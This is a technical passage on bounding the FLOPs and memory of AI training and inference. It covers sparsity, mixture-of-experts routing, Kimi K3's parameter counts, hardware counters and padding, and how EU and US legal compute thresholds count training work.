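A program can skip multiplications by zero without changing the result. Skipping only removes multiply-accumulates from the dense count, which treats every number as nonzero, so the dense count is still a sound upper bound, though it may be loose. If the program has to search for the zeros, the bound must also include the search, because a run might find no zeros and perform every multiply-accumulate in the dense count as well.

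Where the zeros come from determines how much of the saving an analyst can prove. The example transformer's forward pass takes 14.2 billion FLOPs per token if nothing is skipped.

| Zeros | Where the saving is visible | Provable bound, FLOPs per token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention scores for later tokens | In the kernel | 13.7 billion |
| Two of every four weights | In the graph, if it stores the weights in compressed form | 7.8 billion |
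| 90% of weights, in any position | In the graph, if it stores only the nonzero weights | 2.6 billion |
| Activations that happen to be zero | Only in the data | 14.2 billion |

A language model doesn't use attention scores for later tokens, so a causal mask removes them. In a 2,048-token context, this reduces the average number of scores per token from 2,048 to 1,024.5 and saves 3.8% of the forward FLOPs. A kernel that skips whole tiles of 128 × 128 scores still computes 136 of the 256 tiles, so it saves 3.5%. The saving grows with context length, and at 131,072 tokens a dense count, which includes the masked scores, is 1.7 times the FLOPs required.

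The mask depends only on position, so an analyst can count the unmasked scores exactly before the run. But the graph may not show whether the program skips the masked ones. If the graph adds a table of large negative numbers to the scores, the program computes every score and saves nothing. If the mask is a setting on a fused attention operator, the analyst has to know which scores the kernel skips.

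Some chips can skip half the weights in a matrix if every group of four has at most two nonzeros. The compressed form stores two values per group and their positions, so the shape of the stored tensor proves that the kernel needs only half the multiplications. Training benefits less, because the backward pass may not get faster. One of its two matrix products uses the transposed weights, where the groups run in the other direction and may have no zeros, and the other doesn't use the weights. If only the forward pass gets faster, training saves about a sixth of the weight-matrix FLOPs.

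Pruning sets the least important weights to zero, wherever they are. An ordinary kernel still multiplies by these zeros. A sparse format stores only the nonzero weights and their positions, so the checker can read the number of nonzero weights from the graph as the length of an array. If each weight takes two bytes and each position takes four, this format saves memory only if more than two thirds of the weights are zero.

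Zeros in the activations change with the input. If the example transformer used ReLU in its feed-forward blocks and 90% of the resulting activations were zero, a kernel that skipped them would save 27% of the forward FLOPs. Another input might produce no zeros, so the provable bound stays at the dense count. A developer who wants a smaller bound can have the program keep only the k largest activations and discard the rest.

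### Routing tokens to experts

A mixture-of-experts model applies that idea to whole blocks of the network. Each layer has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. By November 2025 every top-ranked open model used this design, according to Sohn and colleagues.

Kladny, Mordig and colleagues (2026) describe the usual router in *Adaptive Inverted-Index Routing for Granular Mixtures-of-Experts*. The router stores one vector per expert and scores each expert by taking the dot product of that vector and the token's vector. The k experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score.

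We can turn the example transformer into a mixture-of-experts model by replacing each feed-forward block with 64 experts, each an eighth as wide as the block, and sending every token to eight of them. This increases the parameter count from 6.57 billion to 36.6 billion. The forward pass still takes 14.2 billion FLOPs per token, plus 17 million for the routers.

Which experts a token goes to depends on its values, and Petrie and Aarne conclude that a standard static graph can't describe this routing in advance. That is true of the individual operations, but the total is easier. Let T be the number of tokens, E the number of experts, n₁ to n_E the number of tokens each expert receives, and c the FLOPs one expert needs for one token. Every token makes exactly k choices, so

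n₁ + n₂ + … + n_E = kT

and the experts take ckT FLOPs in total, however the router distributes the tokens. The checker doesn't have to see the choices to know this, because the router's output is a list of shape T × k. A developer could therefore declare "any eight of these 64 experts" for each token and prove the FLOP count in advance. The guarantee processor would still have to learn the actual choices during the run to check the results.

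A checker that ignores the sum of the experts' token counts gets a much looser bound. In an example from Sohn and colleagues, a layer has two experts that share ten tokens, and D₁ and D₂ stand for the number of tokens at each expert. Each could be as high as ten, so bounding them separately gives a limit of 20 tokens instead of ten. With 64 experts and eight chosen per token, the same method makes the bound on the experts' FLOPs eight times too high. Sohn and colleagues let the programmer restore the lost information by replacing the size of the merged output with the size of the original input, but the checker then needs a proof that the replacement is correct.

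The router can also take a lot of compute, because it scores every expert, including those it doesn't pick. Kladny and colleagues study models with more than a million tiny experts. At the width of the example transformer, scoring a million experts would take 8.2 billion FLOPs per token in each layer, 30 times as much as the original feed-forward block. Their router sorts tokens into groups and scores only a shortlist of experts for each group. During training, the program scans all the experts after every update to rebuild the shortlists, and a bound based on the forward pass alone would leave out that work.

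### The load on each expert and chip

The total number of expert choices per layer is fixed, but the router can distribute them unevenly. In a batch of 16,384 tokens, the router in the modified example makes 131,072 choices per layer, an average of 2,048 per expert. But it could choose the same expert for every token, so the upper bound for one expert is 16,384.

Similarly, a chip that holds m experts processes at most T × min(k, m) choices. If eight chips hold eight experts each, the average is 16,384 choices per chip, but in the worst case one chip gets all 131,072 and the others get none. This matters most for memory. At 16 bits per number, the vectors sent to a chip's experts take up 134 MB per layer on average and 1.07 GB in the worst case. Storing them for all 32 layers during training would take 4.3 GB on average and 34 GB in the worst case.

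Developers train routers to spread tokens evenly across experts. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses Quantile Balancing, which sets each expert's share from the distribution of router scores. Balancing makes the worst case unlikely, but only a rule that the program enforces can exclude it.

One such rule is a capacity limit, under which each expert accepts at most a fixed number of tokens, for example 1.25 times the average, and drops the rest. A dropped token skips that expert and continues through the model. The table shows how this and other rules affect one layer of the modified example. One pass is one token processed by one expert.

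| Rule | Expert passes in total | Most for one expert |
|---|---|---|
| Eight experts per token, no other limit | 131,072 | 16,384 |
| The same, padded to tiles of 128 tokens | At most 139,200 | 16,384 |
| Capacity of 2,560, excess tokens dropped | 20,480 to 131,072 | 2,560 |
| Capacity of 2,560, every expert padded to capacity | 163,840 | 2,560 |
| Up to 12 experts per token | At most 196,608 | 16,384 |

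Dropping tokens can only lower the total compute. If the router sends every token to the same eight experts, those experts process 20,480 of the 131,072 assignments and drop the rest. Padding every expert's batch to its capacity makes compute the same for every input, but 25% higher than with no capacity limit.

Padding to tiles adds at most 127 rows for each expert in use, about 6% for this batch. The percentage is much higher for small batches. A single token sent to eight experts would take up eight tiles, or 1,024 rows, for eight rows of useful work. In Sohn and colleagues' example, with tiles of four tokens, ten tokens need 12 rows if they are split eight and two between two experts, but 16 if they are split five and five. Their dynamic tiling avoids this padding by fitting the size of each tile to the tokens that arrive.

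Capacity limits have become less common. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the usual design as top-k routing that drops no tokens and assigns experts to chips during the run. Total FLOPs remain simple to prove under this design, but the memory bound for each chip is no longer tight. A developer who needs both could let each expert pick a fixed number of tokens, but the expert would then compare a token with later ones, which don't exist yet when the model is generating text.

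If the experts differ in size, the upper bound must be calculated as if every token goes to the k largest. Suppose half the experts in the example have a width of 1,024 and the other half 3,072. The total number of parameters stays the same, but the experts' FLOPs can range from half to one and a half times the previous figure.

The number of experts per token can vary too. *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) trains models in which some experts are empty, meaning that they return the token unchanged without doing any computation. One model has 256 real experts and 128 empty ones in each module. Its published figure of 3.6 billion active parameters is based on an average of eight real experts per token, but that average is only a training target. A sound bound must count every choice as a real expert. If a token makes 12 choices and eight are real on average, the bound is 50% above the average,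 as in the last row of the table.

### Total and active parameters in Kimi K3

Developers usually publish two sizes for mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters and the number active for each token. Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters for the model released in July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro, released that October, as a version of K3 with more post-training.

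K3 has 93 layers. All but one of them have 896 routed experts, and each token uses 16 of these per layer, along with two shared experts. Each routed expert consists of three 3,584 × 3,072 matrices, with 33.0 million parameters in total. The rest of the table follows from the dimensions SemiAnalysis lists, assuming that the shared experts have the same inner width as the routed experts, the gates in the attention layers are full matrices, and the vocabulary has separate input and output tables.

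| Part | Total parameters, billions | Active per token, billions |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 2,722.7 | 48.6 |
| Shared experts | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| Matrices leading into and out of the routed experts | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Routers and the one dense layer | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Attention | 36 | 36 |
| Vocabulary tables | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Image encoder | 0.4 | 0 |
| Total | 2,780 | 104 |

Both totals agree with published figures, including the more exact 2.78 trillion in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. The count is easy to get wrong because the routed experts work on vectors half as wide as those in the rest of the model. A formula that assumed the full width would put the active parameters at about 153 billion. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) found this mistake in production software.

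At two FLOPs per parameter, K3's active parameter count gives 208 billion FLOPs per token and its total count gives 5.6 trillion, 27 times as many. By the 6PD estimate, K3 would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs after 600 billion training tokens if P is the total count, or 16 trillion if P is the active count.

The active parameter count gives a much closer estimate of compute, but it isn't an upper bound because it leaves out the attention scores. Attention compute per token doesn't grow with the context in 69 of K3's layers, but in the other 24, each earlier token adds 61,440 FLOPs per layer. After about 141,000 tokens, computing attention scores and averages in these 24 layers takes more FLOPs than applying all the model's weights. At the end of the million-token context, it takes 1.5 trillion FLOPs per token, more than seven times the figure from active parameters. A compute bound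 therefore has to be calculated from the layers and the maximum context.

A limit on model size has to specify whether it applies to total or active parameters. K3's total parameter count is more than five times a limit of 500 billion, but its active count is only a fifth of that limit. An analyst can prove either count from the graph, since k is a constant in the router.

Memory depends on the total parameter count, because any token may be routed to any expert. K3 stores its routed experts in a 4-bit format, which takes 4.25 bits per parameter including scaling factors. With the remaining parameters at 16 bits, the weights take about 1.56 TB, so they need at least 20 chips with 80 GB each. Although each token uses few experts, a text can use nearly all of them. If routing were random, a text of 500 tokens would leave only about one expert in 8,000 unused.

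A limit on active parameters would also be easy to get around, because a developer can keep adding experts. Doubling K3's routed experts would raise its total to 5.5 trillion parameters but increase the active count by only 0.6%, because the routers would be larger. Developers already add experts for reasons other than avoiding a limit. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model whose developers increased the number of experts per layer from 192 to 256 while keeping the active count at 33 billion, out of 688 billion parameters in total.

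I would use total parameters to limit size and a per-layer FLOP count to limit compute. The total is flawed because it treats every parameter alike. In the models from *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts*, 31.4 billion of about 69 billion parameters are in tables used only for lookups. The published active counts for these models exclude the tables and the output layer, while K3's figure seems to include its output layer, so active counts from two developers may not be comparable.

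### Sparse peak rates

Chip makers often advertise a speed that assumes the two-in-four weight pattern. NVIDIA's B300 has a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for ordinary 16-bit matrix products, and the advertised sparse peak is twice that. The sparse figure includes the multiplications that the chip skips.

Mixture-of-experts models are sparse in another sense, because they use only a few of their experts for each token. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) explains that each selected expert still performs ordinary dense products, since selection doesn't put zeros into its weight matrices. The paper therefore measures utilisation against the dense peak.

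Mixing dense and sparse peak rates can double an estimate. Suppose 1,000 B300s train a model for 30 days at 40% of their dense peak. The Commission's hardware formula gives 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Applying the same 40% to the sparse peak would give 4.7 × 10²⁴. Dividing the run's dense operation count by the sparse peak would give a utilisation of 20% instead of 40%. The error cancels if the utilisation figure and the compute estimate use the same peak.

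An upper bound that assumes full utilisation can use the chip's dense peak rate if the limit covers only the operations the chip performs, since skipped multiplications don't count towards it. If every m × k by k × n matrix product counts as 2mkn FLOPs regardless of method, the bound is sound only if it uses the sparse peak, because a program with suitably sparse weights could reach 4.5 × 10¹⁵ counted FLOP/s on each chip.

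## What the hardware executes compared with what the graph says

A bound on a graph holds for the chip only if the chip does no more arithmetic than the graph contains, and the chip usually does somewhat more. Engineers can measure the difference with hardware counters, which are registers on the chip that record events such as busy cycles.

### What the counters record

An NVIDIA H100 has 132 streaming multiprocessors. In each multiprocessor, the Tensor Cores multiply small matrices at 4,096 16-bit FLOPs per clock cycle, and the ordinary cores do everything else, such as softmax and normalisation, at 256 32-bit FLOPs per cycle.

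There are four common ways to find out how hard such a chip has worked:

| Method | What it uses | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction counts | Arithmetic instructions in each kernel | Reruns the kernel or the whole program | Anything outside the profiled stretch |
| Activity counters | Share of cycles in which the Tensor Cores are busy, and the clock rate | Very little | Number format, and work on ordinary cores |
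| "GPU utilisation" | Share of time in which any kernel runs | Very little | How much arithmetic the kernel does |
| Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) | Tokens per second, times FLOPs per token from a formula, divided by the chip's peak speed | A correct formula for every model | Padding, and any work the formula omits |

Instruction counts are the most detailed hardware measurements. *Hierarchical Roofline Analysis* (2020) lists the NVIDIA counters that record additions, multiplications, fused multiply-adds and Tensor Core instructions. A fused multiply-add counts as two FLOPs. The number of FLOPs in a Tensor Core instruction depends on the chip and the number format. On the V100, one instruction multiplies two 16 × 16 matrices, which takes 8,192 FLOPs, while the usual 16-bit instruction on the A100 takes 4,096. Using one chip's value for the other would double or halve the Tensor Core FLOPs,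 which make up almost the entire count.

The FLOP counters seem reliable. In *Applying the Roofline Model for Deep Learning performance optimizations*, Czaja, Grygielski and colleagues (2020) wrote assembly code with a known number of FLOPs, ran it on an Intel processor and found that the counters' totals matched. But the processor's counters ignore data movement and maximum operations, so they would record no FLOPs for a ReLU.

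Profiling every kernel of a long training run this way would be impractical. A GPU can record only a limited number of events at once, so the profiler often has to run each kernel several times. According to NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide*, the profiler saves the memory the kernel can access and, before each repetition, restores whatever the kernel changed. It can instead rerun the whole application, but then the application has to launch the same kernels every time.

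Activity counters can run continuously. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a study by NVIDIA engineers from May 2026, combines two of them into a metric called Overall FLOP Utilization (OFU):

OFU = Tensor Core activity × current clock rate / maximum clock rate

Suppose an H100's Tensor Cores are busy in 60% of cycles while the clock averages 1,352 MHz, the mean the engineers measured during one long matrix product. The Tensor Cores' maximum clock is 1,830 MHz, so OFU is 60% × 1,352 / 1,830, or 44%. With a peak of 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s, the chip performs about 1.58 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs in an hour. Using 1,980 MHz in the formula, which is the maximum for the rest of the chip, would make the result 7.6% too low.

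The clock reading is a momentary sample, and the clock ranged from about 1,200 to 1,560 MHz during that product. This variation matters little over a long run. In a 50-minute test on a GB200, sampling every 30 seconds instead of every second changed OFU by less than 0.25 percentage points.

The number format is a bigger problem because a chip's peak speed depends on it, but the activity counter doesn't record it. If a job does half its FLOPs in a format with a peak of 2,500 × 10¹² FLOP/s and half in one with a peak of 5,000 × 10¹² FLOP/s, the effective peak is their harmonic mean, 3,333 × 10¹² FLOP/s. This calculation requires the share of FLOPs done in each format, which in NVIDIA's study came from the training software. A FLOP count for a mixed-format job therefore relies partly on the developer's figures.

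OFU also leaves out work done on the ordinary cores. This hardly matters in a normal transformer, because almost all the FLOPs are in matrix products. But a developer who wanted to hide work could run matrix products on the ordinary cores at up to 67 × 10¹² FLOP/s per H100, nearly 7% of the Tensor Core peak. NVIDIA's *Profiling* describes separate activity counters for 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic that could reveal this, although the 32-bit counter would overcount because it also includes integer work.

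The GPU utilisation figure in most monitoring tools can't be used to count FLOPs. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, trained language models on six GPUs. With one sequence per batch, MFU was about 1%, but reported utilisation was already 40–55% on the NVIDIA chips. On AMD's MI210, it was 100% at every batch size.

### How padding adds operations

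Because a GPU computes only whole tiles, it in effect rounds each dimension of a matrix product up. If the tiles have size T_m × T_n × T_k, the first dimension becomes

m′ = ⌈m / T_m⌉ × T_m

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. The same rule gives n′ and k′, and the chip executes 2m′k′n′ FLOPs instead of 2mkn.

Newer kernels also group tiles into clusters, whose tiles share fast memory, and round the number of tiles up to a whole number of clusters. With C_m tiles per cluster along the first dimension,

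m′ = ⌈⌈m / T_m⌉ / C_m⌉ × C_m × T_m

The table applies both rules to a product of two 4,100 × 4,100 matrices, with tiles of 128 × 128 × 64.

| Clusters | m′ | n′ | k′ | Extra FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,224 | 4,224 | 4,160 | 7.7% |
| 2 × 1 tiles | 4,352 | 4,224 | 4,160 | 11.0% |
| 2 × 2 tiles | 4,352 | 4,352 | 4,160 | 14.3% |

With dimensions of 4,096, none of these cases would need padding. But a multiple of 128 doesn't always avoid padding, because some kernels use other tile sizes. One H100 kernel in NVIDIA's study has tiles of 256 × 160, and 160 doesn't divide 4,096. It would round n up to 4,160 and execute 1.6% more FLOPs than necessary.

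Padding matters most for small matrices. With 64 × 64 × 64 tiles, the hardware would execute 58.7 million FLOPs per batch for the digit network, 2.3 times the count from its graph.

### Tests on single matrix products

*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* measured padding on H100 and GB200 chips by profiling square matrices with sides from 128 to 16,384 in steps of 128, and about 1,000 more with random sides.

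| Side of the matrix | Average extra FLOPs | Largest extra |
|---|---|---|
| At least 4,096, multiple of 128 | 2–3% | About 9% |
| At least 4,096, random | About 5% | About 12% |
| Below 512 | Not given | Over 50% |

The extra work also depends on which kernel NVIDIA's library chooses. For most formats it chose a family called nvJet, whose kernel names include the tile and cluster sizes. For these kernels, the rounding formula came within 1,000 FLOPs of the measured count in every case tested, on products that take billions of FLOPs. For TF32, a format for faster 32-bit products, the library chose other kernels on the GB200. These did up to 33% extra work on small matrices, and their names don't include all the sizes the formula needs.

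The engineers then tested OFU itself on 3,500 products, 500 for each of seven combinations of chip and format. They ran each product repeatedly for five minutes and compared OFU with the utilisation calculated from 2mkn and the measured speed. On the H100 with 16-bit numbers, OFU was off by 1.90 percentage points on average, and correcting for padding cut this to 0.06. On the GB200, the average error after correction was 0.7 to 1.2 points, depending on the format. The paper gives OFU's accuracy after correction as within two points, but the error was larger for 5% of the products in the GB200's 4-bit format.

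For a job with a utilisation of 25%, an error of two percentage points is 8% of the FLOPs. The correction needs a separate profiler run for each product, so the figures for real training jobs don't include it.

### What 608 training jobs showed

The same engineers compared OFU with MFU for 608 jobs that an NVIDIA research group ran on H100s over two weeks in 2025. The jobs used between 8 and 5,888 GPUs. The Megatron-LM training software calculated each job's FLOPs from a formula.

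MFU averaged 25.1% and OFU averaged 25.0%, but the averages were this close because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. On individual jobs, the two figures differed by 6.2 percentage points on average, and their correlation was only 0.53.

The engineers traced some of the largest gaps to two mistakes in the formula. Without the 82 jobs affected, the correlation rose to 0.78. The paper's abstract presents 0.78 as the result for all 608 jobs, although that figure covers only the remaining 526. Leaving out jobs with a known fault is reasonable, but an inspector who receives a reported MFU doesn't know which formulas are faulty. Even among the 526, one job in six had a gap of more than ten points.

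The paper ends with a third mistake, which occurred in a different group of jobs and was the only one of the three that made the count too low.

| Model | MFU as reported | OFU | MFU after correction | Mistake in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, 288 GPUs | 54.27% | 25.58% | 18.45% | Counted the experts at the model's full width |
| 8-billion-parameter model with several kinds of layer | 24.51% | 15.56% | 17.8–18.0% in a later, similar job | Counted every layer as attention plus a dense block |
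| 8-billion-parameter video model, 256 GPUs | 26% | 34% | 33% | Left out recomputation |

The 288-GPU job had looked like one of the most efficient in the company. Its experts worked on vectors of 512 numbers, but the formula used 2,048, which inflated the count about threefold. Correcting the formula moved MFU from more than twice OFU to 28% below it. The paper doesn't explain the remaining gap. Recomputation is one plausible cause. Padding is another, because experts split the work into many small products.

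In the later job with several kinds of layer, OFU was 18.5–18.7%, within a percentage point of the corrected formula's result. The paper concludes that large gaps consistently came from faulty formulas, not the counters. That fits the three cases, but the paper doesn't explain the average gap of 12 points for the 48 jobs on 16 GPUs. Agreement was better for large jobs, with an average gap below five points in every group with 768 GPUs or more.

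Averaging over time also strengthens the correlation between OFU and MFU. In a month of training on 6,144 GB200s, it was 0.72 from moment to moment but 0.98 across the 174 jobs. Counters therefore look accurate enough to catch a formula that is wrong by a factor of two or three, at least for large jobs, but they can't yet confirm a total to within a few percent.

The video model is the most worrying case for someone enforcing a limit, because its formula missed about a fifth of the work. A job could have exceeded a limit on executed FLOPs while its reported total stayed below that limit. The first two mistakes could only have caused false alarms.

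### Graph counts checked with a profiler

Independent researchers have also compared graph counts with instruction counts. *Pagoda* (Prashanthi, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025) calculated the FLOPs of five models from their ONNX graphs, then profiled the models on an NVIDIA RTX 3090.

| Model | From the graph, billion FLOPs | Measured, billion FLOPs | Measured ÷ graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (images) | 526.63 | 579.89 | 1.10 |
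| MobileNetV3 (images) | 29.31 | 46.44 | 1.58 |
| YOLOv8n (object detection) | 565.75 | 545.09 | 0.96 |
| LSTM (text) | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| BERT Large (text) | 5,064.72 | 5,835.23 | 1.15 |

MobileNet has many layers with few channels, while the kernels use tiles of 64 or 128. To check that padding caused the gap, the researchers changed one layer's channel count to a multiple of the tile size. The gap for that layer fell below 6%.

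One paper studied a small Jetson device but profiled a different GPU, because the Jetson lacks some of the necessary counters. The paper justifies this on the grounds that a model's FLOPs don't depend on the hardware. That is true of the count taken from the graph, but the measured count includes padding, which can change with the chip and the kernels.

YOLO is the only model for which the chip executed fewer FLOPs than the graph count. A graph count can therefore be higher or lower than the number of FLOPs executed, even when the graph is fixed and the formulas cover every operator.

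### Changes made after the graph is written

A compiler's usual rewrites mostly lower the operation count, but fusion can raise it, because the compiler may copy a low-compute operator into several kernels to avoid storing its result. This barely changes the total in a transformer.

Replacing the algorithm for a large operator has more effect. Winograd's method for convolution can compute four outputs of a 3 × 3 filter with 16 multiplications instead of 36, though it needs some extra additions. Czaja and colleagues timed three convolution programs, and the Winograd program was the fastest even though it reached only 31% of the processor's peak speed, compared with 86% for the best direct method.

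The layout of data in memory can also increase the work the hardware does. Intel's library can store channels in blocks of eight, which pads a three-channel image with five empty channels. When the researchers forced the library to use this layout for a simple elementwise function, the FLOPs doubled and memory traffic quadrupled. By default, the library would have chosen a better layout.

The largest changes come from emulated precision, in which a chip builds an accurate product out of several less accurate ones. NVIDIA's *cuBLAS* (2026), the manual for the company's matrix library, explains how to do this for 32-bit numbers. The library splits each number a into three 16-bit numbers:

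a = a₀ + 2⁻⁸a₁ + 2⁻¹⁶a₂

Multiplying two such sums gives nine partial products, so the Tensor Cores execute 18mkn FLOPs instead of 2mkn. A setting outside the program can turn this on without changing the graph. If every matrix product in the example transformer's training ran this way, the total would rise from 8.53 × 10²² to 7.7 × 10²³ FLOPs.

For 64-bit numbers, the library cuts each matrix into slices of 8-bit integers and multiplies the slices. Using 7 slices per matrix requires up to 49 products, and using 10 requires up to 100. By default, the library inspects the matrices to decide how many bits it needs. The amount of computation therefore depends on the values in the matrices as well as their shapes, whereas static counts assume it depends only on the shapes. It is still bounded, because the library switches to the chip's own 64-bit arithmetic if the product would need more than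 the 79 bits that fit in 10 slices.

A newer method needs only 15 or 16 products of 8-bit integers, according to *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026). But for 40,960 × 40,960 matrices, the method increased the memory footprint from about 37.5 GB to 120 GB, so a memory bound that counted only the tensors in the graph would be far too low.

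AI training rarely needs 64-bit numbers, so this matters more for scientific computing. But it shows that any rule that counts only floating-point operations misses integer products. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 2)* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes a design, not yet built, for a 64-bit Fourier transform that does no 64-bit arithmetic. It would instead use low-precision matrix products and 203 to 281 ordinary integer instructions per output, and a FLOP counter would miss the integer instructions.

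The choice of kernel can vary between runs. NVIDIA guarantees identical results from the same library version on the same type of chip, except when several streams of work run at once or when 64-bit emulation is on. With several streams, the library may pick different implementations. If emulation runs out of workspace, the library may switch to ordinary arithmetic, so the number of operations can depend on how much memory is free.

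### Making a graph bound hold on the chip

What the hardware executes doesn't matter if a limit counts every matrix product as 2mkn operations. If the limit applies to executed operations, the proof needs an extra step, and there are three ways to supply it.

One option is to prove a bound for each kernel. The rounding formula covers every matrix size, so one proof per kernel would be enough. The formula closely matches nvJet on the tested sizes, which suggests that it is right but doesn't rule out an exception at other sizes. Since nvJet is proprietary, NVIDIA would probably have to write the proof or give an inspector the code.

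Another option is to fix the choice of kernels, so that the checker knows which formula applies. NVIDIA's cuBLASLt already lets a program select an algorithm and reuse it. The developer would also have to declare the library version, the chip and the emulation settings. The job would run slower if the library would have found a better kernel, and the checker would have to check the job again after each library update.

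A slack factor avoids the need to know the exact kernel. Rounding adds at most C_m × T_m − 1 to the first dimension, with similar limits for the others. Suppose the library never uses tiles larger than 256 × 256 × 64 or clusters larger than 2 × 2. If every dimension is at least 4,096, the executed FLOPs are at most

(1 + 511/4,096)² × (1 + 63/4,096) ≈ 1.285

times 2mkn. This is a sound slack factor of 28.5%. The 12% from NVIDIA's tests is only the largest value that anyone happened to measure.

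For the example transformer, fixing the kernels gives a much tighter bound. Suppose each chip processes 4,096 tokens at a time and uses the kernel with 256 × 160 tiles, in clusters of 2 × 1, for every product with a weight matrix. In the forward pass, padding then adds 1.2% to the computation for those products. Attention needs a separate bound because its kernels work on smaller matrices.

A single slack factor fails for small matrices. When a model generates text for one user, the input for each new token is a one-row matrix, and a kernel with 64-row tiles would do 64 times the necessary work. No reasonable factor covers emulation either, so the developer would have to turn emulation off or declare it.

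Fixed kernels with a proved formula for each are the best choice for an exact limit. A slack factor is good enough for large training jobs well below the limit, and it needs far less cooperation from the chip maker.

### What counters can't settle

Readings from hardware counters include padding, emulation and whatever else the chip does, but they don't make these proofs unnecessary, because they are only as trustworthy as the machine that reports them. NVIDIA's monitoring software needs administrator rights, which the operator of the data centre normally holds. The operator can also pause the software, which leaves the readings blank. A gap in the record isn't evidence of cheating, since the operator may have paused monitoring so that developers' profiling tools could use the same counters.

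*Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes another NVIDIA interface, which adds up counter values continuously and so misses no bursts of activity. The interface reports only the finished metrics, not the raw values, so an outsider can't easily check the data behind them. Counters that enforce a limit would need the same protection from tampering as a guarantee processor.

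Counters also don't separate useful work from waste. NVIDIA supplies a test program that keeps an A100's Tensor Cores about 93% busy without training anything. Padding and repeated work also raise the reading. This is harmless if the limit is on executed operations, because all of them count, but it matters if the limit is a proxy for how capable the finished model is. In that case, a correct formula for the model's FLOPs is more informative because it leaves out padding and repeated work.

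A proved bound and a hardware counter can be used to check each other. If a trustworthy counter records more FLOPs than the bound allows, either an assumption in the proof was false or the chip did undeclared work. A reading below the bound is weaker evidence that the chip did only the declared work, because a job that uses much less than its bound leaves room for hidden work.

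## From a bound on one workload to a legal compute threshold

A legal threshold applies to a model, and a model is usually the product of many jobs. Developers pre-train it on a large body of text, fine-tune it on smaller collections, and often use other models to generate part of the training data. A bound on one graph covers only one of these jobs. To compare a model with a threshold, someone has to decide which jobs and operations count and add up their bounds.

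### The thresholds in December 2026

| Law | Threshold | What counts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | 10²³ floating-point operations | Compute that directly contributes to parameter updates | Guideline since July 2025 |
| EU, models presumed to have high-impact capabilities | 10²⁵ floating-point operations | Cumulative compute used for training | In force |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | The original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications | In force |
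| New York, RAISE Act | The same | The same | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The 10²³ figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOPs and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The threshold is only indicative, so the rules exclude a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs only to transcribe speech, and they can cover an unusually capable model trained with less than 10²³. The Commission first proposed 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). It raised the figure after deciding that several of its smaller reference models, which academics and nonprofits had trained for research, were unrepresentative.

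Neither European number seems to have changed since then. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk systems, but the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) finds that the amendment did not roll back anything already in force. Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, apparently by mistake, since the European Commission published them on that day in 2025. Enforcement has begun. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026.

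In the United States, the 10²⁶ figure goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the number and the unit, starting in California. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the definition in SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025. Legislators had already narrowed the bill by excluding models below the compute threshold, according to an analysis in the California Assembly's *SB 53*.

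New York's RAISE Act originally combined a threshold of 10²⁶ "computational operations" with a minimum training cost of $100 million (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). Lawmakers then replaced this test with California's definition in an amendment the governor signed on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Large developers must register with the state by 1 January 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration is open. In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to adopt the 10²⁶ threshold. Its law also requires a yearly independent audit (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

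These state laws may not last in their present form. A December 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). As of September 2026, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law (Morrison Foerster, *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, 2026).

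### What counts as training in the EU

Cumulative compute covers all work that contributed to the model's capabilities. Because training methods change quickly, the European Commission gives examples instead of a complete list:

| Work | Counts toward cumulative compute? |
|---|---|
| Anything that directly contributes to parameter updates | Yes |
| Writing synthetic training data that the public can't access, including discarded samples | Yes |
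| Training weights that the developer later merges into the model or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Writing synthetic data that the public can access | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (simulated attacks on the model) | No |
| Experiments that contribute only through lessons people learn from them | No |
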